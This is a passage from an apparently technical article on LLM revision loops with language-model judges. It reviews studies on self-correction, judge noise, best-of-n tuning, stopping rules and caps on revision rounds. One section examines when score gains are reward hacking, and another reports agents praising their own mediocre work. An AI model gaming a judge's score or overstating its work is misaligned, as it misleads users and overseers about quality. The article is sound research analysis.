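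The wording of the instruction matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to revise their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to change the answer increased damage to correct answers more than they increased repairs of wrong ones.

Revising often helps newer models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction improved results for most models and types of task. But it also changed up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong on two very difficult benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at a word-association game because it revised too often. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that, without new information, asking a model to revise works much like asking it to answer again. That would explain why revision can replace a right answer as easily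 as a wrong one.

Accidental damage can build up in longer documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 interactions, three frontier models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the content through occasional but severe errors. The models were carrying out editing tasks rather than responding to a critic, so the figure doesn't predict how much damage revision loops would cause, but it shows that a capable model can seriously damage a document without trying to satisfy a judge.

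### A loop that lost quality with or without feedback

Table recognition is a good test of these causes because a fixed program can compare every version with a correct answer. A model receives a picture of a table and writes HTML that reproduces it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as both generator and judge. The judge received the picture and the latest version, gave a score from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. The generator then wrote a new version from the picture, the previous version and the list of errors.

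Each run had eight iterations, a first draft followed by seven revisions. The fixed program treated each table as a tree of rows and cells and measured how much editing would turn one tree into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Neither model saw the correct answer or this structural score.

Average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 tables from company reports (the FinTabNet dataset). Nearly half of the drop came at the first revision. On 272 tables from more varied documents (OmniDocBench), average quality rose by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better. Severe losses, of more than 0.10, occurred in 11.8% of the FinTabNet tables and 4.4% of the OmniDocBench tables.

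Kim then ran the loop without the judge's list of errors, keeping only the previous version and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 FinTabNet tables that both loops completed, the average loss was 0.0122 with or without the judge's feedback, so the feedback was not necessary for the loss.

The feedback still affected individual tables. The generator returned the table unchanged in 54% of rounds with feedback and 84% without it. The two loops' results for the same table differed by 0.04 on average. Feedback gave the better result for 35 tables and the worse result for 30, so its helpful and harmful effects roughly cancelled out.

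The judge's complaints were also a mix of right and wrong. A language model checked 48 of them against the correct tables and found that 28 contradicted the correct answer, while 12 identified real errors. Quality rose in 11 of the 12 cases where the generator acted on a real error, and fell in 13 of the 16 where it acted on a complaint that contradicted the correct answer. When Kim labeled the complaints without seeing the model's labels, that last figure weakened to 13 of 20.

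Most of the contradictory complaints concerned layout conventions. For example, FinTabNet puts a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column, but the judge's feedback called for a heading across the full width of the table. When the generator made that change, the structural score fell. Part of the measured damage is therefore a disagreement about format. A reader might not mind the change, but nobody asked people to rate the tables.

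The average loss may also vary between runs. When Kim later reran the loop without feedback, the average change was close to zero. The cause is unknown, although the provider had served the model from more than one system. The finding that feedback made no net difference therefore rests on one run of 99 tables.

### Better versions existed, but the judge missed them

Revision produced some better tables. Keeping the version with the highest structural score out of the eight would have raised quality on both datasets. Letting the judge choose gave little of that gain. The table shows the average change from the first draft under different ways of choosing a version.

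| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last revision | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random version | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Highest judge score, random if tied | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Best version by the structural score | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On FinTabNet, keeping the first draft beat every choice based on the judge. On OmniDocBench, the judge's recovery was between 20% and 28%, depending on how the program broke ties.

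The judge gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different versions on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. Even when the structural scores differed by at least 0.05, it tied 42% of pairs on FinTabNet and 24% on OmniDocBench. These ties explain why choosing the earliest of the tied versions looks good on FinTabNet. Quality tended to fall over the rounds, so a rule that favours early versions does well even if the judge's scores contain no information.

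Judges based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave finer scores with fewer ties, but on FinTabNet they still chose no better than chance. When the original judge compared two versions directly, it agreed with the structural score only 48% to 49% of the time. When the judge scored the same versions three times, all three scores matched in only 69% of cases.

These results are more consistent with a judge that is too noisy to guide revision than with one that is easy to exploit. The score barely distinguished the versions, and the loop never used it to choose which version to revise next.

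### Telling the generator what to leave alone

To reduce accidental damage, Kim also tested instructing the generator to treat the previous version as the default and to change rows, columns or merged cells only on clear visual evidence. Two loops without feedback started from the same stored first drafts, one with this instruction and one without.

With the instruction, severe losses on FinTabNet fell from 17 of 476 tables to 4, a statistically significant difference. On OmniDocBench they fell from 6 of 272 to 2, which could be chance. Average quality did not improve on either dataset.

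In a smaller exploratory test on 99 FinTabNet tables, the protection, measured by the share of tables with a severe loss, disappeared when the judge's feedback was present.

| | Ordinary instruction | Instruction to preserve structure |
|---|---|---|
| With the judge's feedback | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Without feedback | 8.1% | 1.0% |

One possible reason is that the generator treated each complaint as enough evidence to make a change. The test can't confirm this, partly because outputs exceeded the length limit more often in some conditions than in others.

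Five other generators, each tested on 100 tables with the same judge, followed the pattern in Zhang's formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 and gained 0.09. Kimi K2.6 had the best first drafts, at 0.86, and lost 0.06. The other three showed no significant change.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the requirements

Feedback made no net difference in the table study, but it can do great harm when the judge lacks information about what the answer should contain. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 answers to prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords. Two small models wrote the answers and revised them once using feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program checked all 1,664 constraints before and after revision.

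A "blind" judge saw only the answer, not the request or its constraints. After its feedback, the generators fixed 90 constraint violations and introduced 331 new ones, and the share of constraints met fell by 14.5 points. When told only to revise, without a judge, they fixed 98 and introduced 56, and the share rose by 2.5 points. Most of the damage therefore came from the feedback.

Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly complained about 185, and the generators broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere. This split is approximate because each stored report held at most 12 complaints, and many reached that limit. Still, bad feedback seems to have increased accidental damage as well as causing direct harm, since the generators broke only 56 constraints in total when given the bare instruction.

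The researchers continued revising a subset of 300 answers for three rounds. With the blind judge, the share of constraints met fell from 0.851 to 0.731, 0.706 and then 0.683. With bare revision, it reached 0.899. A judge that could see the instructions also produced gains, but they shrank from 4.8 points in the first round to 0.2 in the third.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. A more realistic version of the experiment showed the judge the user's request but removed the constraints, as if they were in separate standing instructions. Revising on this judge's feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points, breaking 66 constraints and fixing 28. Two reruns gave almost the same result.

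### When "revise" is the most harmful feedback

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 factual questions and 300 GSM8K problems. The blind judge saw the factual questions without the source material, and the maths solutions without the problems. The table shows the percentage correct after one round, including a condition in which a program reported only real failures.

| Feedback | Constraints met | Factual answers | Maths solutions |
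|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Program's list of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the factual questions, bare revision did almost as much harm as the blind judge, though the loss was small enough to be due to chance. On the maths problems it did far more harm, making 69 of the 265 correct solutions incorrect. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a generator can recheck an instruction by rereading it but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. An unexplained request to revise can then lead the model to doubt a correct answer.

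Much of the difference arises because there were over seven times as many right solutions to spoil as wrong ones to repair. By the published totals, bare revision repaired about 11 of the 35 wrong solutions (31%) and spoiled 26% of the right ones. Revision with a judge also had an advantage, because the generator left a solution alone if the judge reported no fault. Even a poor judge can therefore limit accidental damage by sparing some drafts from revision.

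The comparison also casts doubt on one of the gains that Zhang reported. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the maths solutions in both experiments, but 88% of its first attempts were right in this one, compared with only 17% in Zhang's test on the same benchmark. A gap this large suggests that Zhang's procedure for the first attempt lowered the model's accuracy and that revision partly made up for it, much as in the Self-Refine writing task.

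Feedback from an informed judge doesn't always help. After feedback from Gemini, which had seen the maths problems in the informed condition, the generator broke 29 solutions and fixed 23. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, informed feedback improved results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, while blind feedback lowered them on all three. Withholding the requirements therefore did harm with both judges, but whether supplying them helped depended on the judge.

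Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the tests. Of 81 testable statements, 32 met the standard set in advance, but most of the quantitative predictions from their theory did not. The successes included the predictions that blind feedback does harm and that the harm grows over three rounds. It is less certain that the harm depends on how accurate the complaints are, because the researchers arrived at this explanation after their first predicted ranking had failed, and each later test of it compared only three conditions.

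### Correct feedback that models don't carry out

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correct feedback is sufficient by replacing the judge with a program that reported every remaining error correctly. Nineteen models had up to eight revisions to meet constraints on length, required words or sentence structure, with 480 tasks of each type. The same program checked whether they had succeeded.

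The average success rate across the three types ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models differed most when a text had to have an exact number of words and keep certain words or phrases. The table shows the percentage of these tasks completed by each point.

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
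| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

When Llama 3.1 8B and the similarly sized GLM-4 9B both revised GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%, so the gaps did not come from the first drafts. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the corrections. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when the program's corrections ranged from 10 fewer words to 20 more.

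Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. On the length task, removing the earlier conversation made two of the models more likely to write something new, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) had found similar resistance to outside feedback. Its experiments ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but did not identify the cause.

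A generator that ignores a correct complaint fails to improve the draft, which is different from damaging it. An evaluator who looks only at the final score could mistake this failure for a bad judge. Strong current models almost never failed this way on these tasks, so it mainly matters for loops with smaller or older generators. But Jiang and colleagues measured only whether the text met the listed constraints, not whether the writing remained good, so a model could have reached the exact word count with padding.

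### Which losses are reward hacking?

Showing that a loop has exploited its judge requires a rising judge score, falling quality, and evidence that the judge influenced the change through either its feedback or its choice of drafts. Evidence of influence matters because the generator and judge are often the same model and share preferences. According to Kim, the generator tends to rewrite tables towards layouts it learned in training, even without feedback. A judge with the same training might score the new layout higher, even though nothing in that loop was pushing for a high score.

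Reward hacking doesn't explain the fall in reasoning accuracy that Huang and colleagues observed, the corrupted documents, or the maths solutions that got worse when models were simply told to revise, because none of these models was working towards a judge's score. It doesn't explain the average loss in Kim's loop either, since that loss was just as large without feedback.

Some of Kim's individual tables are better candidates for reward hacking. The judge's feedback called for a layout that contradicted the correct answer, the generator produced it, and the structural score fell. If the judge then scored that table higher, the case involved both wrong feedback and reward hacking, because following a mistaken judge's feedback is one way to raise its score. Across all the revisions that changed both scores, the judge's score and the structural score moved in opposite directions 35% of the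 time on FinTabNet and 55% on OmniDocBench. Some of those revisions were improvements that the judge marked down, so the figures don't measure the rate of reward hacking.

The losses from blind judges are clear cases of wrong feedback, but it's unclear whether they were also reward hacking. Kumar and colleagues deliberately used a program to score the revisions, so their results don't show whether the judge preferred the damaged answers.

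The essay and translation experiments provide stronger evidence of reward hacking, because the judge's scores rose while people saw little or no improvement. Even there, the term describes the unearned rise in scores better than it describes every drop in quality. The essay experiment had no bare-revision control, so it can't show whether the late fall in human marks came from the judge's advice or from rewriting the same essay five times.

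## How many drafts or revisions are too many?

The best limit depends on how good the generator's drafts already are, what mistakes the judge makes and how serious a wrong acceptance would be, so no single number suits every system. Iyengar tested several fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Every rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight in at least one setting.

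How strict the judge should be depends on the number of attempts. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent's single attempt repaired 32.5% of software faults. Discarding attempts that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method therefore used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

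### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, resampling until the judge accepts can't hurt, although the precision ceiling limits the gain. But a subtle bug in live software can do far more harm than an admission of failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* assigns a value of 1 to each correct accepted program, a penalty to each wrong accepted program, and a value of 0 to a task with no accepted program. The experiment used 200 sampled programs for each task in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The benchmark's ordinary tests acted as the judge, and a much larger set of tests measured true quality.

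The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the calculation assumed computing was free. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a penalty of 10, in a simplified model of the same data, almost every generator did best by making no attempt. Some older model families, such as Code Llama, did best with many more attempts at low penalties, and the researchers found no intuitive reason why.

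The paper's figures for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show where the limit comes from. The model gets 87% of its tries right on the easy tasks, which are about 58% of the total, and 13% right on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of all tasks that end at each attempt.

| Attempt | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Correct acceptances per wrong one |
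|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

An attempt is worth making if its value in the last column is higher than the penalty. The best limit is two attempts with a penalty of 1, one with a penalty of 2, and zero with a penalty above about 5. Someone who looked only at accuracy would never stop, because the share of tasks with a correct answer keeps rising, from 56% after one attempt towards 72%. Over the same range, the share with a wrong accepted answer rises from 11% to 28%.

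The odds get worse because each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Hard tasks make up 42% of all tasks, but 83% of those still open after one rejection and 97% after two. If every task were equally difficult, the odds would be the same at every attempt, and the best policy would be either no attempts or unlimited attempts. The low limit in this example therefore comes from the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

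### Tuning best-of-n with labelled drafts

When a program keeps the highest-scoring draft instead of the first acceptable one, the right n depends on the quality of the drafts at the top of the judge's ranking. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method that looks for the n at which average true quality peaks. It has three steps:

1. Collect a set of drafts and record both the judge's score and the true quality of each.
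2. Convert each score to a judge rank $u$, with 1 at the top, to get true quality as a function of rank, $r(u)$.
3. Find the n at which a small increase would leave average quality unchanged.

Setting the derivative of the earlier formula for expected quality, $f(n)$, to zero gives the equation that HedgeTune solves numerically:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The term $1 + n\ln u$ is positive only for ranks above $e^{-1/n}$, which at 16 drafts are the top 6% of the judge's ranking. Raising n makes those ranks more likely to win and the rest less likely. At the solution, the two effects on quality cancel. In the earlier example, where quality peaked at the judge's 92nd percentile, this happens at about n = 12.5.

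A solution to this equation can also be a low point or the smaller of two peaks, since not every judge produces a single peak. It is safer to estimate average quality for every n under consideration. For one request with M labelled drafts, sorted from the lowest judge score to the highest, with true qualities $q_1, \dots, q_M$, the estimate is

$$\hat{f}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{M}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{M}\right)^n\right].$$

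Averaging this over many requests gives a curve, and the developer can choose the n at which it peaks. When n is large, the estimate depends mostly on a few labels. With 100 labelled drafts, the top-scoring one carries 15% of the weight at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws n drafts and picks one at random, choosing draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the judge's score. When λ is zero, every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 5, a draft scoring 0.9 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5. HedgeTune searches for the λ at which judge rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected drafts, because raising λ further would then bring no gain in true quality.

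Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The number is a Poisson variable with mean μ, plus one so that there is always a draft. For any given average judge score, a theoretical distribution of outputs reaches that score with the smallest possible KL divergence, but sampling from it directly is impractical. Best-of-Poisson reaches the same score with at most about 0.007 nats more. It therefore raises the judge score efficiently, but it doesn't protect against the judge's errors. In the experiments, true quality rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n.

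The benefit therefore comes from the tuning. When Khalaf and colleagues reversed a judge's preferences among the top 5% of summaries, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 drafts or more. With judges trained on preference data, tuning let all three methods stop near their peak. When a judge's ranking conflicted with quality throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the judge.

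However, calibration needs true-quality labels, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting once from a stronger but more expensive model. This tunes the cheaper judge to agree with the more expensive one, but does not remove mistakes that both make. Khalaf and colleagues also tested only reward models, whose finely graded scores largely avoid the ties that a prompted judge produces.

### Penalising drafts that look unfamiliar

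In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) proposed a correction that doesn't need quality labels for training. It lowers the scores of drafts unlike those the judge usually receives, on the assumption that the judge is least reliable on unfamiliar drafts.

A reward model converts each draft into a long list of internal numbers before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict those numbers from the generator's ordinary answers. The network predicts well for familiar text and badly for unusual text, so its error measures how unfamiliar a draft is. The adjusted score is

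$$J_{\text{cautious}}(x, y) = J(x, y) - w\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the judge's internal numbers, $P$ is the prediction and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is called *pessimism* because it assumes the worst about scores it has reason to doubt.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct. The penalty network was trained only on answers to grade-school maths questions from GSM8K.

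| Benchmark | Judge alone, at its best n | Judge alone, 512 drafts | Judge with penalty, 512 drafts | Penalty alone, 512 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and the result at 512 drafts was better than the best result from the judge's score alone. On the two harder benchmarks, the program did best when it ignored the judge's score and picked the most familiar draft. The judge's scores were misleading on those benchmarks, and combining them with the penalty recovered only part of the loss.

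Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A simple program that checked for the final line would also have caught the wrong answer.

The method also needs access to the judge's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. Choosing $w$ well takes some labelled examples. The penalty lowers the score of a correct but unusual solution and does nothing about a flaw that is common in the generator's writing. Yu and colleagues did not test the method on revision, where rewrites can differ systematically from first drafts, so a network trained on first drafts might penalise every rewrite, good or bad.

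### Which revision should the loop keep?

A revision loop needs a rule for when to stop and a rule for which version to keep. The four common rules deal with different problems.

| Rule | What it limits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a fixed number of rounds | the length of the search | most of the damage happens in the first round or two |
| Stop when the judge finds no fault | needless edits to an approved draft | the judge misses real faults or invents false ones |
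| Accept a revision only if it wins by a margin | changes that win through random variation in scores | a bias adds more points than the margin |
| Keep the earlier draft on a tie | edits that the judge can't tell apart | the judge clearly prefers the worse version |

A loop can combine all four. Keeping the earlier draft when two drafts tie takes almost no extra work, and it helps wherever quality tends to fall over successive rounds, as it did for financial tables in the table-recognition study.

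Requiring a rewrite to win by a margin screens out more rewrites that score higher only by chance, but it also rejects more real improvements. Suppose the judge's score for any draft varies at random with a standard deviation of one point, and the program scores both versions afresh in each round. A rewrite of equal quality then outscores the original half the time. Requiring a lead of more than one point cuts that to 24%, and requiring more than two points cuts it to 8%. But the chance of accepting a rewrite that is one point better also falls, from 76% with no margin to 50% and then 24%.

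Requiring a minimum score gain can't correct a judge's bias. In the bus timetable example, every revision gained exactly one point, although one improved the summary and two made it worse. A rule that required a one-point gain would have accepted all three, and a two-point rule would have rejected all three.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop that combines several of these rules. One model criticises an answer, rewrites it, and then compares the two versions. If it prefers the rewrite, the loop continues from that version. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the earlier one. The loop also stops after ten rounds, but the average run took 3.4.

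One revision loop compared versions as it went. GPT-4 preferred its answers 98.4% of the time over those from a method in which the same model wrote ten answers and picked the best. When the alternative was a loop that revised without comparing versions, GPT-4 had no clear preference after one or two rounds, but after more rounds it chose the first loop's answers up to 72.5% of the time. This suggests that comparing versions matters more as a loop gets longer.

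However, another model judged most of these results. If GPT-4 and the model in the loop both rate fuller or more polished answers higher, the loop could win without producing more useful answers. One test avoided this problem by asking for the acronym of a title, which has a right answer. The loop got 81.2% right, against 74.8% for a single attempt, a real gain but a much less dramatic result than the 98.4%.

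Cayir and colleagues also tested how reliable the stopping decision was by showing the judge the same pairs ten more times in random order. The judge chose the first revision over the original every time. By the fourth revision, it repeated its earlier choice about 80% of the time, and for the last pair, where the loop had stopped, it did so close to 50% of the time.

The judge's decision to stop was therefore close to random. A judge that picks between the current draft and its revision with even odds accepts one more revision on average before it stops, and each accepted revision could do accidental damage. If the revision had to win in both orders of presentation, and the two verdicts were independent, the average would fall to a third of a revision.

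### What extra rounds add depends on the feedback

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra rounds of revision helped on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 judged each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. In self-directed revision, the model saw only its previous answer and could decide when to stop. In guided revision, it also saw which criteria that answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model met every criterion.

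| Model | First answer | After 4 self-directed revisions | After 1 guided revision | After 4 guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.9% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Across all 34 models, self-directed revision changed the score by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Models stopped on average at around the third or fourth turn, when even the best met every criterion on less than a third of the problems. A generator's own judgment that its work is finished is therefore a poor reason to stop, but further revision without new information would probably not have helped much.

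Most of the benefit of guided revision came in the first revision. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 63 points in the first revision, 13 in the second, and about 4 in the next two together. Llama 3.1 8B still gained nearly 4 points in its fourth revision, so a limit on revisions that suits a strong model can stop a weaker one too early.

The guided scores are high partly because the feedback came from the same checklist used to score the answers. They show that models can fix correctly identified faults, but not that the answers were otherwise close to perfect. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the criteria, models met those but still struggled with the rest. If a judge overlooks a problem, more rounds of revision usually won't fix it.

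Much of the benefit came from knowing the requirements. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist but no advice on how to fix its answer, its final score was 75.8% instead of 31.3%. A developer whose loop needs many rounds should therefore check whether the original request left out a requirement the judge scores.

### Why a cap doesn't repair the judge

A cap on the number of rounds gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't make a mistake less likely in any given round. Suppose a draft has a flaw that the generator can't fix, so any pass is a false one, and in each round the judge independently has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. The draft passes within ten rounds 89% of the time, and a cap of three rounds lowers that to 49%.

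In a real loop, the risk can be higher or lower than this. A judge that detects the flaw once may detect it every time, which makes later versions with that flaw less likely to pass. But its critiques may also help the generator hide the flaw. In both cases, a loop that stops at the first pass returns the first version the judge accepts, whether that version is correct or has a flaw the judge missed.

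The cap also helps only if the loop has a safe fallback when it runs out of rounds. A system that returns the last draft anyway saves time but doesn't avoid the bad answer. In the penalty calculation, stopping early was worthwhile because the program could return no answer and incur no penalty. In practice, the fallback might be to pass the task to a person or label the draft as unapproved.

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule for generators that adapt to the judge. The rule requires a log of past runs with a true label for every round. In a new run, it compares the judge's recent scores with the scores that correct and wrong drafts received at the same round in the log, then computes a measure of evidence called an *e-value*, which averages at most 1 when the draft is wrong.

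Because of that average, a wrong draft can reach an e-value of 100 at most 1% of the time. If a ten-round loop accepts only drafts with an e-value of at least 100, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 10%. Keeping that 10% limit over twenty rounds would require a threshold of 200. A longer search therefore needs stronger evidence at every step, but an ordinary loop applies the same standard no matter how many rounds it runs.

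This simple version is strict and needs a lot of data. Reaching an e-value of 100 takes about a hundred labelled wrong drafts for each round. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to relax the threshold while keeping the guarantee. In a simulation where the judge's preferences drifted away from the right answer, the actual rate was 8.2% with a limit of 10%. They also tested the rule on protein design, but not on loops that revise text.

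The guarantee applies to the false-acceptance rate across all runs, including those that return nothing. If 100 runs return 20 drafts and 10 of those are wrong, the rate is 10%, even though half of the drafts users receive are wrong. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the logged ones, so a new generator or a different kind of request would require a new log.

### Setting a cap from a small pilot

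Most developers can start with a simpler test. They run the loop on about 100 typical requests with a generous cap, say five revisions, stopping at the first draft the judge accepts, and record the round in which each run ended. People who don't know the round or the score then mark each accepted draft right or wrong. One label per run is enough to compare every smaller cap, because a run that ended in round three would have returned nothing under a cap of two.

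The numbers in this table are invented. In the value columns, each right answer counts as 1, each wrong answer subtracts the penalty, and the score is 0 when the loop accepts nothing.

| Revisions allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted | Value with a penalty of 1 | Value with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 34 | 22 |
| 1 | 58 | 10 | 32 | 48 | 28 |
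| 2 | 66 | 14 | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| 3 | 69 | 18 | 13 | 51 | 15 |
| 4 | 70 | 21 | 9 | 49 | 7 |
| 5 | 71 | 23 | 6 | 48 | 2 |

The best cap is two revisions if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and one revision if it does three times as much harm. The developer has to choose the penalty for wrong answers before looking at the results, because it is easy to find one that justifies almost any cap.

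A pilot this small can't show which of two similar caps is better. The third revision added three right answers and four wrong ones, and those numbers could easily be reversed in another sample. When two caps are this close, the smaller one uses less compute and leaves less room for the judge's errors. The winner's curse applies here too, so the measured value of the winning cap is probably an overestimate. Testing that cap on 50 new requests would give a fairer estimate.

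Iyengar's results suggest that a pilot can be enough to choose a good setting even when it predicts accuracy poorly. In one programming test, the largest errors in predicted success averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 percentage points, depending on the budget. The chosen settings were 0.2 to 1.2 points worse than the best in hindsight, because most of the error affected all the settings alike.

The developer should repeat the pilot after changing the generator, even to a better one, because a larger share of the new generator's mistakes may get past the judge. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. If the judge gives scores instead of a pass or fail, resetting its threshold can help. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the stronger generator's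 wrong answers than of the weaker one's. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 still did, which is what chance would produce.

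## Does replacing, combining or rotating judges help?

Changing who judges may remove some errors that a limit on rounds leaves in place. Some errors come from the conversation the judge has read, some are specific to one model, and some are common to most models. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | distortions from earlier rounds | whatever the model misjudges in the text itself |
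| Different model | the first model's quirks, including a preference for its own writing | the new model's quirks and any errors the two share |
| Panel that votes or takes the lowest score | inflated scores from a minority of judges (voting) or from any judge that others contradict (lowest score) | errors that most judges share (voting) or all share (lowest score) |
| New judge each round | quirks that a later judge objects to | quirks that no later judge objects to, and shared errors |
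| Judge outside the loop | none, though it can expose the inside judge's errors | errors that both judges share, which stay hidden |

### The same model as a separate judge

In the essay experiment, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores close to people's. Anthropic's March 2026 account of its harness describes a separate judge that also had its own instructions. Agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in design. A separate judge still tended to be generous, but the engineer found it much easier to make that judge sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

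In early runs the judge found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer tuned it over several rounds by reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. For the web designs, the engineer also gave the judge scored examples. In the coding harness, every criterion had a minimum score, so a high score on one could not make up for failing another.

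How much the judge helped also depended on the generator. The judge caught meaningful problems throughout the build when the generator was Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably alone, and for those parts the judge was unnecessary overhead.

This evidence comes from engineering experience. Anthropic reported no comparison in which only the separation changed, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from separation and how much from better instructions.

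### A different model

A judge from another model family should share fewer blind spots with the generator. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that verification across model families is more reliable than self-verification.

The choice of judge also affects how useful the feedback is. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge picked up to three improvements from a list of eight and wrote advice, which a generator used to revise its answer once. A separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the revisions higher than the original answers in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Advice from Qwen3-30B-A3B led to larger gains than advice from GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison. The grader belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, so a bias toward its own family can't explain the larger gains from Qwen's advice.

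Changing the judge doesn't always help. In the table-recognition study, Kim found no change of judge that reliably beat picking a version at random.

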